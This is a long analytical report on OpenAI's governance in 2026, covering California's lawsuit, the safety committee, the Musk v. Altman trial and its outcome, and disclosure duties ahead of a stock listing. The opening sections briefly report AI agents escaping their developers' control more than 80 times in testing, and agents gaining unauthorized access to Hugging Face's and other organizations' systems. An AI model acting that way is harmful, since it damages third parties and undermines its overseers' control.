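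The lawsuit casts doubt on how well the regular meetings with regulators work. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation and answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. But OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the office learned this only through the investigation, it was probably not getting enough information from the meetings.

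OpenAI disputes this picture. Its spokesman said that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He has a point, since Anthropic's and Meta's models also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. But Not For Private Gain called OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious, and neither of the other companies is controlled by a charity that promised to put safety first.

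California wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. Counting misled customers instead could make the total far higher. The court orders would matter more because they could force OpenAI to make changes that the committee did not require.

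The court can decide the state's claims without judging whether the Foundation's directors did their duty. But the complaint alleges that OpenAI put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If the state proved that OpenAI Group's directors made safety decisions to favor growth and speed, it would also have evidence that they broke the rule to consider only the mission. The lawsuit may give the state access to records the committee has never published.

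### Why an effective committee can look idle

Suppose OpenAI plans to release a model in March, the committee asks for another month of tests, and the model comes out in April. Outsiders would see only a late release, just as they would if the engineers had needed the extra month and the committee had approved the model without reading the results.

A strict committee may rarely have to refuse approval, because managers who expect it to be strict will fix the obvious faults before asking. An idle committee would also rarely refuse, so counting vetoes does not show whether a committee is strict or idle. The two formal delays that Kolter described are consistent with either.

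Accidents are also hard to interpret. The Hugging Face attack could mean that the committee was careless, that nobody told it about the warning signs, or that its power over internal testing was unclear, and each of these problems would need a different remedy.

An outsider would need to know what the company first proposed, what the committee asked for and what changed as a result. OpenAI has good reason to keep some of this confidential, because test results can expose security flaws. It could still publish the number of reviews, the length of each delay and the size of the committee's staff without helping an attacker.

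In November 2025, Not For Private Gain proposed five indicators to follow over the next year. The evidence on them so far is mostly discouraging:

- **Directors who take their two sets of duties seriously:** OpenAI has published nothing about how they handle conflicts.
- **A new independent director with relevant expertise:** Christiano fits this description.
- **An independent and qualified chief executive for the Foundation:** There was none by early September 2026.
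- **Full-time staff and outside experts for the committee:** None were publicly known by early September.
- **More openness:** The 2024 resolution that defines the committee's powers was still private in September.

OpenAI has since allowed more outside examination. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. The protocols provide for an on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and publication. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had already investigated the Hugging Face attack and published their findings in August. The new assessments could give the public more independent evidence on whether the company's safeguards work. They would provide evidence about the committee only if the assessors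 also examined what the company tells it and how it responds.

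## What did Musk v. Altman decide?

Elon Musk asked a federal court in Oakland to undo the recapitalization and remove Sam Altman and Greg Brockman from their jobs. On 18 May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims the same day. Nobody ruled on whether OpenAI had broken a promise to him or whether the recapitalization was lawful. But Musk had won some important rulings before the trial, and the case revealed much that OpenAI had kept confidential.

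### From the first complaint to the trial

Musk first sued in a California state court on 29 February 2024, accusing OpenAI of putting profit ahead of its founding agreement. He withdrew that suit in June and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August. In November he expanded it to 26 claims, some of which concerned competition rather than charity. He added Shivon Zilis and his own AI company, xAI, as plaintiffs, and Microsoft as a defendant.

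Musk also asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit before the trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused on 4 March 2025. In her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), she noted that Musk had produced emails but no contract or gift document. She called it "a toss-up" whether his donations had created a charitable trust. She agreed that using the public's money to turn a nonprofit into a for-profit would cause irreparable harm, and she offered an early trial.

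In April 2025 the judge split the case into two phases. The first covered Musk's donations and the promises he said he received in return. The antitrust and false advertising claims were left for the second phase, along with OpenAI's counterclaims. That August she dismissed two racketeering claims, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025).

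OpenAI and Microsoft then asked the judge to decide the first phase without a trial, which she could do only if the important facts were not in dispute. She mostly refused on 15 January 2026. Her ruling, which FindLaw published as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, left in place four claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, and one against Microsoft.

Musk dropped two of the five claims, both for fraud, on 25 April, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. Jury selection began two days later. To prove ordinary fraud, he would have had to show that Altman and Brockman knew their assurances were false and that he reasonably relied on them. Dropping the fraud claims probably simplified his case, but they were the claims that Brockman's private notes would have helped most to prove.

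### What Musk had to prove

Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* lists the claims and defendants on the verdict form. The elements below come from the January ruling.

| Claim | Defendants | What Musk had to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Altman, Brockman, the OpenAI Foundation | He gave property intending to create a trust for a charitable purpose, and they broke its terms |
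| Unjust enrichment | The same three and OpenAI Group | They received a benefit at his expense, and it would be unjust for them to keep it |
| Aiding and abetting the breach of trust | Microsoft | It knew of the breach and gave substantial help |

A donor can create a charitable trust without signing a trust document, but the gift needs a specific purpose. For example, a gift to a hospital for medical research can create a trust, but a gift for the hospital's general use does not. OpenAI argued that Musk's donations were for general use. Musk said he had donated on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit.

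Gonzalez Rogers ruled that a jury would have to settle this. She also rejected OpenAI's argument that a donor must add conditions beyond the charity's existing mission. That is sensible, because otherwise the donors who most agreed with a charity's mission would have the least power to enforce it.

The evidence on Musk's terms was mixed. In September 2017 he told his co-founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. This shows that Musk cared about the legal form. But OpenAI pointed out that he had already given most of the money by then. He had also considered other structures himself, and proposed that OpenAI attach itself to his car company, Tesla, "as its cash cow". The promise to open-source technology was also weaker than he claimed, because OpenAI's certificate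 of incorporation qualified it with "when applicable".

Musk claimed unjust enrichment, which does not require a trust. He argued that he and OpenAI had an implied agreement about his donations, so a court could make the defendants return what they gained by ignoring it.

### Could a donor sue at all?

OpenAI argued that Musk, as a donor, had no standing to sue, but Gonzalez Rogers disagreed. California's highest court decided in 1964 that people with a "special interest" in a charitable trust may sue alongside the attorney general. In 2005 a California appeals court let a donor who had endowed a professorship at UCLA enforce the terms of the gift. The Restatement of Trusts, a summary of American law that courts often follow, excluded donors in its 1959 edition but included them in 2012, and Gonzalez Rogers followed the newer edition.

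OpenAI's other objection was that Musk had not given it the money directly. He gave through YC.org, a nonprofit that received donations for OpenAI before OpenAI had its tax exemption, and later through donor-advised funds. A donor to such a fund takes an immediate tax deduction, gives up ownership of the money, and can then advise the fund on which charities should get it. OpenAI relied on a case in which a donor had lost a suit over his fund's fees. The judge found Musk's case different because he was suing the charity that received the money over how it used the gift. She added that a ruling for OpenAI would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

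She also rejected the argument that only Delaware law could govern the question, reasoning that OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California, had its main office there and had allegedly broken its duties there. OpenAI's lawyers had reserved a similar argument in their 2025 dealings with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Other judges do not have to follow her ruling, but it would help Bonta if he ever sued over OpenAI's charitable duties.

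However, in March 2025 the judge found that Musk and Zilis lacked standing to sue over self-dealing by OpenAI's directors, because California allows such suits only by a charity's current directors, officers and members, or by someone the attorney general authorizes. A donor might therefore be able to enforce the purpose of a gift but not challenge a contract between the charity and a company its chief executive partly owns.

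### What Microsoft knew

To win against Microsoft, Musk had to show that the company actually knew of a breach, not just that it suspected one. His best evidence was a March 2018 email from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, written after Altman had told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Scott replied, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He added that he could not imagine they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could build a closed, for-profit business on top of it.

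Microsoft answered that nobody had told it of any duty to Musk, and that OpenAI had promised in their contracts that the deals would not breach obligations to anyone else. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, testified that Musk had never complained to him about the investments. The judge thought a jury could reasonably find for either side. Scott's question about what donors knew suggests that Microsoft saw a possible problem early, but it doesn't show that Microsoft knew OpenAI was breaking a trust.

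### How much Musk gave and how much he wanted

The best figure for Musk's donations is $38 million, which Gonzalez Rogers used in January 2026, after both sides had exchanged evidence. It includes quarterly gifts of $5 million in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million for office rent up to September 2020. In her March 2025 order she wrote "$44+ million", but that was early in the case, on what she called a cursory record. Press reports also used $45 million. By the trial, OpenAI was using $38 million too, according to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026).

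Reports of what Musk demanded vary even more:

- $134 billion is the amount of OpenAI's value that his expert witness, C. Paul Wazzan, traced to the donations, according to Daily Journal.
- $150 billion appears in Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, among other reports.
- Up to $180 billion is CNBC's figure for the gains Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give up, as cited by SiliconANGLE (2026).

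The $134 billion figure is the most reliable because it comes from Wazzan's testimony in court, but it is still only one side's estimate. It is about 3,500 times what Musk donated. Wazzan had been testifying for an hour when the clerk interrupted with news of a verdict, and the court never decided whether his method was sound.

Musk said the money should go to OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. If OpenAI Group had paid the Foundation all $134 billion, the Foundation's stake of about 22 percent in the company would have lost roughly $30 billion in value. Its net gain would have been about $104 billion, borne by the other shareholders. Musk would have received nothing directly, but his company would have faced a much weaker competitor.

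### When did Musk know enough to sue?

A statute of limitations sets a deadline for suing. For these claims, the time could start when Musk discovered the alleged wrong or when he should have discovered it. He then had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment, according to FindLaw. He sued on 5 August 2024, so the cutoffs were 5 August 2021 for the first claim and 5 August 2022 for the second. A claim was too late if its time had started before its cutoff.

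| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Musk starts to suspect that he is "being swindled", as he later testified |
| 31 August 2018 | Altman sends him draft terms for OpenAI LP, the for-profit subsidiary |
| 6 March 2019 | Altman sends him a draft of the announcement |
| 11 March 2019 | Musk asks Altman to make clear that he has no financial interest in the for-profit |
| July 2019 | Microsoft announces its $1 billion investment |
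| 14 September 2020 | Musk makes his last payment |
| September 2020 | Musk writes publicly that OpenAI "is essentially captured by Microsoft" |
| **5 August 2021** | **Cutoff for breach of charitable trust** |
| 2022 | Musk concludes that OpenAI is operating as a for-profit, by his account at trial |
| **5 August 2022** | **Cutoff for unjust enrichment** |
| January 2023 | Microsoft announces a further $10 billion |

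Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually, so he could not see the full extent of the change until much later. Before the trial, he said he discovered it in 2023, when Microsoft's $10 billion investment became public. FindLaw's account of the trial gives the date as 2022, when he saw OpenAI valued at $20 billion. The charitable trust claim would have been timely with either date, but the unjust enrichment claim would have been too late if he made the discovery in the first seven months of 2022.

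Musk had some evidence for a later start. Altman told him in 2019 that investors in the new company "should never expect a profit". There is no evidence that Altman also told him how high the profit cap was, or mentioned that OpenAI had moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. A donor who knew only what Altman had said could have believed the charity was still doing most of the work.

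But Musk did not have to know everything for the limitations period to start. By March 2019 he knew that OpenAI had a for-profit arm with outside investors, which was the basic fact he later sued over. His public comment in 2020 weakens his case further, because he was already accusing OpenAI of serving Microsoft, and a donor who believed that had good reason to ask what had happened to the charity's assets. Even counting back three years from his first lawsuit, in February 2024, his claims would have been late, because the cutoff would be February 2021, after that comment.

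Musk also argued that the breach was not complete until the 2023 investment, which he said removed the profit caps. The January ruling does not support that claim. Microsoft's return on the investment was still capped at $60 billion, although the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from January 2025. Musk had a stronger case for calling the caps "illusory", since growth at that rate could eventually have made them irrelevant.

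### The verdict

The jury was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers had the final decision. Judges rarely use advisory juries. Musk asked for remedies that a judge normally decides, such as the return of gains and the removal of executives, but Gonzalez Rogers could still ask a jury for its view of the facts.

The jury unanimously found that both the charitable trust claim and the unjust enrichment claim were brought too late. The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours, after hearing 11 days of live testimony from more than 20 witnesses, according to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging*.

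The jurors' speed is little indication of how strong Musk's other arguments were, because the verdict form required them to skip every remaining question if they found both claims late. They therefore did not consider whether Altman, Brockman or OpenAI had done anything wrong. The claim against Microsoft failed because it depended on the charitable trust claim. The jurors also skipped two of OpenAI's other defenses. One was that Musk's delay had unfairly harmed the defendants. The other, Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports, was that he had "unclean hands", partly because he had tried to hire away OpenAI's employees for a rival business.

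Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding at once. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot".

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality", while OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that it was "not a technical decision, it's a substantive one". Savitt is right that the jurors had to judge the facts and that they rejected Musk's account of when he learned them. But he overstated the verdict when he said the jury had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts", because the jurors reached no conclusion about what Altman and Brockman had promised or whether they kept their word.

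### The appeal and the claims that remain

The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the ruling set "a precedent to loot charities". The ruling is a weak precedent for looting charities because it concerned one donor's delay in suing. If other courts follow the pretrial rulings on standing, it would be easier for donors to sue.

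By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a written final judgment or an appeal. One possible reason is that the second phase is unfinished. In federal court, a losing party usually cannot appeal until the judge has resolved every claim or entered a separate final judgment on some of them. *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) reports that in July Musk won an order that could lead to the court considering his antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft. Those claims may be difficult to prove. *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) points out that witnesses spent much of the trial describing how intense competition in AI is.

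An appeal on the time limit would also be hard to win, and Fortune (2026) reported that the judge herself suggested this. When Musk knew enough to sue is a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn a trial judge's findings of fact. The advisory jury may complicate the appeal slightly. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that such a verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. The Ninth Circuit would therefore have to review the judge's own findings rather than simply defer to the nine jurors.

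### What the court left open

No court has decided whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, so no one has established that OpenAI broke one. The judge came closest in March 2025, when she called the existence of a trust a toss-up, but most of the evidence wasn't available yet.

The legality of the October 2025 recapitalization is also undecided. The attorneys general only agreed not to object to it, and the court did not approve it by dismissing Musk's claims.

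The finding about Musk's delay does not prevent either attorney general from suing. California's attorney general has ten years to sue over charitable assets, so a claim that arose when OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in March 2019 could remain open until 2029. But Bonta would have to overcome his conditional promise not to object to the recapitalization. Another early donor could try to use the ruling on standing, but would have to explain not suing sooner despite years of public reporting about OpenAI's structure.

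### What the public learned

Although Musk lost, his lawyers obtained documents that no regulator had published. In September 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over important planning documents about the restructuring, according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*. The judge's own summary of the evidence settles some questions about Microsoft's profit caps:

| Microsoft's investment | Most it could collect | Multiple |
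|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, July 2019 | $20 billion | 20 |
| $2 billion, March 2021 | $12 billion | 6 |
| $10 billion, January 2023 | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | 6 at first |

The cap on Microsoft's first investment was therefore 20 times the money it put in, not the 100 times that the Fletcher School reported. The Economist's report of a 20 percent annual increase was correct, at least for the largest investment.

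The recapitalization helped Microsoft. In October 2025 these three caps totaled about $104 billion, counting one annual increase, and Microsoft exchanged its capped interests for shares worth around $135 billion. The annual increases would have raised the caps to that level by January 2027, but Microsoft would have received that much only if OpenAI had earned enough to pay it. Microsoft's gains from further growth are also no longer capped.

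Another document shows that Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft in February 2022. One objective was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk". This was nearly three years before OpenAI publicly proposed to end the nonprofit's control, and 15 months before Altman told Congress that this control helped keep OpenAI focused on its mission. The reference to private benefit suggests a worry about losing the charity's tax exemption. The plan was to reduce the charity's role, though a charity's directors could have dealt with that risk by limiting the commercial business instead.

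Brockman's private notes from 2017 attracted the most attention. After a November meeting with Musk, he wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". By "b-corp" he meant a for-profit company with a social purpose. He also thought it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him.

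The notes are good evidence that Brockman had doubts he did not share with Musk, but weaker evidence about what OpenAI eventually did, because he was writing about converting the nonprofit itself. Sixteen months later, OpenAI instead created a subsidiary and left the nonprofit in charge. Authors and newspapers suing OpenAI over copyright have demanded to see more of the journal. OpenAI is resisting the demand as an invasion of Brockman's privacy.

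The trial also produced Zico Kolter's account of the safety committee's delays and the sworn testimony about Altman's candor, both of which might have stayed private without the suit.

### Former employees, critics and investors

The case gave other people a way to be heard in court. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, who had little prospect of bringing such a case themselves, asked to file a brief arguing that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented them.

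In 2025, the lawsuit also led OpenAI's lawyers to send subpoenas, which are binding demands for evidence, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized the company, including The Midas Project and Encode, an AI policy group. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, said a sheriff's deputy had served him at home and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about a California AI safety bill. OpenAI said it was trying to find out whether Musk was funding the groups, and noted that Encode had supported him in court. The Midas Project and Encode both said he did not fund them.

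OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about funding, because it had accused Musk of running a campaign against it. Messages about state legislation seem much less relevant. A small nonprofit can spend a lot on legal fees even if it successfully resists a subpoena, and others may decide that criticizing OpenAI is not worth the risk.

The suit exposed investors to the risk that a judge would undo the structure they had paid for. OpenAI complained that Musk was trying to damage its ability to raise money, but it still closed a $122 billion round in March 2026, a month before the trial. The verdict removed the most immediate threat to a stock listing. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) described the listing as still on track.

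The suit may also have affected the recapitalization. In March 2025 the judge indicated that she would be inclined to stop the business from leaving the nonprofit's control if Musk's donations had created a trust, according to Fortune (2025). Two months later OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The attorneys general probably had more influence on that decision, but OpenAI's directors also had to consider what might happen at a trial.

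### Is a rival fit to enforce a charity's purpose?

OpenAI says Musk sued to hurt a competitor. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) accused him of using press attacks, "harassing legal claims" and a "sham bid" for its assets to slow it down while he built a rival. Altman and Brockman told the jury that Musk had demanded control of OpenAI, stopped funding it when they refused, and objected in court only after OpenAI had succeeded and he had started xAI. The judge wrote that Musk's February 2025 bid for the nonprofit undermined his claim of irreparable harm.

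Musk's side answers that the defendants' conduct matters more than the plaintiff's motives. His lawyer, Steven Molo, repeatedly told the jury, "You can't steal a charity." He compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos. Musk had given the charity millions of dollars and asked for any damages to go back to it. OpenAI's directors were unlikely to sue themselves, and Bonta declined to join the case in April 2025.

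A rival has some advantages as an enforcer. Few donors could have paid for a case of this size against both OpenAI and Microsoft, and Musk knew OpenAI's early history first-hand. But a rival gains from almost anything that weakens the charity's business, including remedies that would leave the charity worse off. A rival can also settle when it suits him, or wait to sue until the harm to his competitor would be greatest.

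California's attorney general could reduce this problem by granting a private person "relator status", which lets that person bring a case at their own expense while the attorney general keeps control of it. A wealthy rival could then pay for the lawyers without deciding what the charity should accept. Musk and Zilis asked Attorney General Rob Bonta for this status, but he had not replied when the judge ruled in March 2025, and the case went to trial without him.

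## What must OpenAI disclose before and after a stock listing?

To list its shares, OpenAI Group would have to publish audited accounts, the main risks of its business, the Foundation's powers over it, and its executives' dealings with the company. As a private company, it publishes very little of this. But US securities law would not require OpenAI to report every dangerous incident, because the law protects investors, and a danger to the public may not affect the share price.

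### What the public can read at each stage

| Stage | Document | Who can read it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | Annual tax return | Anyone | Assets, grants, directors, executives' pay, some dealings with insiders |
| Private public benefit corporation (PBC) | Statement under section 366 of Delaware law, at least every two years | Shareholders | Progress on the public benefit |
| Initial public offering (IPO) | S-1 registration document | Anyone, once the company files it publicly | Audited accounts, risks, ownership, lawsuits, insiders' dealings, use of the money |
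| Listed company | Annual and quarterly reports, notices of major events, proxy statements | Anyone | Updates on most of the same subjects |

The Foundation's tax return gives little detail about the business. It shows what the Foundation's shares are worth but does not include audited accounts for the company. When OpenAI announced its IPO filing in June 2026, it had not publicly disclosed how much money it was making or when it planned to turn a profit, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026).

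Section 366 of the Delaware Code has more to do with the mission. It requires a PBC's statement to include the objectives the board has set, the standards it uses to measure progress, factual results based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The statement must cover the interests of people the company affects as well as its public benefit. But the board chooses the objectives and the standards. OpenAI's board could set a goal of giving more people access to AI, count weekly users, and report strong progress. It could also count serious incidents in tests of AI agents, which would be far more informative, but section 366 does not require that.

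OpenAI Group does not have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its certificate of incorporation or bylaws require it. The company became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, so its first statement is due by about October 2027, which may be after the IPO. The annual mission report that OpenAI promised California is a separate duty.

Investors in a private company get the information they negotiate for. Securities law bans fraud in private share sales, but it generally doesn't require a disclosure document when every buyer is wealthy or a professional investor. OpenAI could therefore raise $122 billion in March 2026 without publishing financial statements.

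### From a confidential draft to the first sale

A US company usually goes public in five steps:

1. It submits a draft S-1 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose staff review it privately.
2. The staff send written comments, and the company answers them and revises the draft, often several times.
3. The company files the S-1 publicly, together with the earlier drafts.
4. Executives and bankers present the company to large investors in a sales campaign called a road show.
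5. The SEC declares the registration effective, the company and its banks set a price, and the shares start trading.

The SEC does not judge whether the shares are a good investment. Its staff could demand a fuller description of the Foundation's powers, but they could not reject the listing because they disliked those powers.

The SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* requires a company to file its registration statement publicly at least 15 days before its road show. That is a short time to study a company as complicated as OpenAI. Anthropic published its prospectus 24 days before its shares began trading in November 2026.

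The earlier drafts could be especially revealing because OpenAI submitted the first by 8 June 2026, before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Once OpenAI publishes that draft and the later version, anyone can compare how it described the risks of its agents before and after the attack. Until then, the drafts may have less legal protection than the word "confidential" suggests. The JOBS Act protects the confidentiality of drafts from smaller companies, but OpenAI's revenue is far too high to qualify. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns that this protection does not extend to the private reviews that SEC staff offer at their discretion, and advises companies to request confidential treatment separately.

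### Why OpenAI has not listed yet

OpenAI has submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC but has not published it, so nobody outside the process knows how the draft describes the company's governance. *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the filing, is only a few sentences long, partly because the rule that allows such announcements limits them to an outline. OpenAI wrote that it expected the filing to leak, had not decided on timing, and wanted to do some things that were "likely easier as a private company".

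In September, Altman told Fortune that "given everything happening with safety", it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public". *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) called this the first on-the-record confirmation that OpenAI would not list in 2026. A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned about AI, which set off calls to slow its development. By 1 December, OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes.

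Safety is unlikely to be the only reason for the delay. Eleven weeks before Altman's interview, Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI might wait until 2027. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) cites a report that Altman had rejected an earlier listing at a lower price and was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. Anthropic went public that November despite the alarm that its own former employee had started. Garfinkle wondered whether AI leaders found it easier to talk about apocalyptic fears than about present concerns.

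Altman's reason could still be sincere. A company that may have to slow its training or delay a model has good reason to avoid public shareholders who would sell at the first sign of either. In September, OpenAI would also have had to describe several investigations whose results it could not predict.

The delay affected ordinary investors through SoftBank, which is listed in Tokyo, even though OpenAI is private. SoftBank expected to hold about $65 billion of OpenAI by October, and its shares fell by as much as 13 percent on the June report. SoftBank's shareholders depend heavily on OpenAI, which does not publish its accounts.

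### SEC rules that may change before 2027

The SEC keeps its main list of required disclosures in Regulation S-K, which dates from 1982. In January 2026 its chairman, Paul Atkins, began a review of the entire regulation. Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Announces Comprehensive Review of Regulation S-K* (2026) reports his view that too much immaterial information can hide what investors need to know. Several proposals followed:

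| Proposal | Status | Possible effect on OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Let companies report every six months instead of every quarter | Proposed in May 2026; not final on 1 September | Investors wait longer for news of an incident |
| Limit executive pay disclosure mainly to the chief executive and finance chief | Proposed on 13 November 2026 | No required pay figures for the company's president, Greg Brockman |
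| Scrap federal rules on shareholder proposals | Announced in September 2026 | Shareholders may find it harder to get a vote on, for example, a safety report |

The first proposal could matter most for safety. If a large company's agent caused a serious incident in July, quarterly reporting would require the company to file a report covering that month by early November. With six-month reporting, the first regular report covering July would be the annual report, due around the start of March. Lawyers widely expected the SEC to adopt this proposal soon despite considerable opposition, according to Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting* (2026).

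The May package would also extend lighter requirements to many companies below a new $2 billion threshold, which OpenAI would greatly exceed. The package's provisions on share offerings and company size were expected to take effect as early as 2027 if the SEC adopted them by the end of 2026, according to Maynard Nexsen's *SEC Proposes to Fundamentally Reshape the Rules Governing Public Company Reporting* (2026).

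The pay proposal will take longer. According to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026), the existing rules remain in force, and if the SEC adopted new ones in 2027, most companies would not have to follow them until 2029. The proposal in the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) would also amend the agency's rules on share ownership and insiders' transactions.

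The SEC has moved to end its rules on shareholder proposals (Beyoud, 2026, *SEC moves to scrap rules on shareholder proxy proposals*). The effect of ending them is harder to predict because state law might still give shareholders some rights. Shareholders would lose less at OpenAI than at most companies, since the Foundation chooses the directors whatever the other shareholders want.

### What the S-1 would have to cover

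| Part of the S-1 | What the rules require | OpenAI facts to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Risk factors | The main reasons the investment is risky | On safety and security, directors may not consider shareholders' returns; a committee of the charity can halt a release |
| Control and ownership | Large shareholders, and the rights attached to each class of shares | The Foundation owns about 22% but appoints every director |
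| Legal proceedings | Material lawsuits, including cases the company knows a government is planning | California's lawsuit over the agent attacks; Florida's lawsuit; Musk's remaining antitrust claims |
| Dealings with insiders | Transactions above $120,000 in which an executive, director or large shareholder has a material interest | Contracts with companies in which Altman, Brockman or other directors hold stakes |
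| Use of proceeds | The main purposes of the money, with approximate amounts | About $1.4 trillion in computing commitments, as Altman counted them in November 2025 |

**Risk factors.** In Fortune, the coalition of nonprofit and labor groups called OpenAI's governance a "structural liability" and predicted that ordinary investors would suffer if shareholders' returns ever clashed with the charity's obligations. OpenAI could easily write such a warning, since it told earlier investors that it might never make a profit. Describing the Foundation's power accurately would be harder. OpenAI could mislead people who buy shares because they trust the safety structure if it exaggerated that power, or people who expect every decision to favor profit if it understated it.

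SEC Chairman Atkins and the agency's director of corporation finance consider risk factor disclosures too long and defensive, according to JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026). One of their ideas, a set of standard baseline risks, could shorten the usual warnings about recessions and competition, but no standard text would fit a company whose directors must ignore its shareholders on some questions.

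Companies must attach important contracts to the S-1, though they may black out some terms. OpenAI would therefore probably have to publish the contract that gives the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee its right of approval. Critics have asked for that document since the recapitalization. Stock exchanges let a company skip some rules on independent directors when one holder has most of the votes in board elections, as the Foundation does. Even if OpenAI used that exemption, its promise to California to keep a majority of independent directors would still apply.

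**Legal proceedings.** In June 2026, a few days after OpenAI announced its filing, 42 state attorneys general opened an investigation. New York subpoenaed records on advertising, user data, minors and internal policies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026). OpenAI said in an emailed statement, quoted in an Associated Press story on PBS, that it would respond "constructively" and already had measures to protect users. Tom's Hardware (2026) described the subpoena as an attempt to gather information rather than an accusation. Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman that month after a criminal inquiry.

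A company can generally leave a lawsuit for damages out of this part of the S-1 if the claim is worth less than 10 percent of its current assets. If OpenAI had $100 billion in current assets, it could leave out a $9 billion claim. It would have to add together similar cases, such as suits by families who blame ChatGPT for a suicide, but even a large group of them might stay below the limit, though they could matter a great deal to the public.

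**Insiders.** An S-1 must disclose transactions in which insiders have an interest, covering the last full financial year and the two before it. For a listing in the first half of 2027, that period would start in January 2024 and include OpenAI's May 2024 data deal with Reddit. OpenAI would also have to describe how it reviews such deals and identify any that did not go through that review. The filing would make public some of the information about conflicts of interest that the House Oversight Committee requested in May 2026, and OpenAI could face penalties for inaccuracies. The ten Republican attorneys general who wrote to the SEC that month wanted OpenAI to disclose conflicts and executives' transactions publicly, and warned that it could otherwise face investigation under securities laws, Bloomberg Government reported.

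**Use of proceeds.** OpenAI could satisfy this rule with a fairly general answer, such as computing power and working capital. An $80 billion offering would pay for less than 6 percent of OpenAI's $1.4 trillion in commitments. Investors would therefore learn more from the sections on debt and future spending, which would indicate how soon the company would need to raise money again.

### What makes a fact material

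A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding whether to buy or sell. The Supreme Court developed this test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) and *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). For an uncertain event, courts weigh both its likelihood and the size of its effect. Suppose a lawsuit has a 5 percent chance of costing OpenAI $6 billion in sales. The expected loss is $300 million, less than 1 percent of the $50 billion in annual revenue that OpenAI forecast in September 2026. A 5 percent chance of a court order that stopped all training is more likely to be material, because the whole company depends on new models.

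A company must disclose a material fact only if a rule requires it or if omitting it would make the company's existing statements misleading. Some rules apply whether or not a fact is material. Line items in Regulation S-K, for example, have no general exception for immaterial facts, according to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Optimizing the U.S. Public Company Disclosure Framework* (2026).

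### Who pays for a false or incomplete statement

Investors would rely mainly on two provisions:

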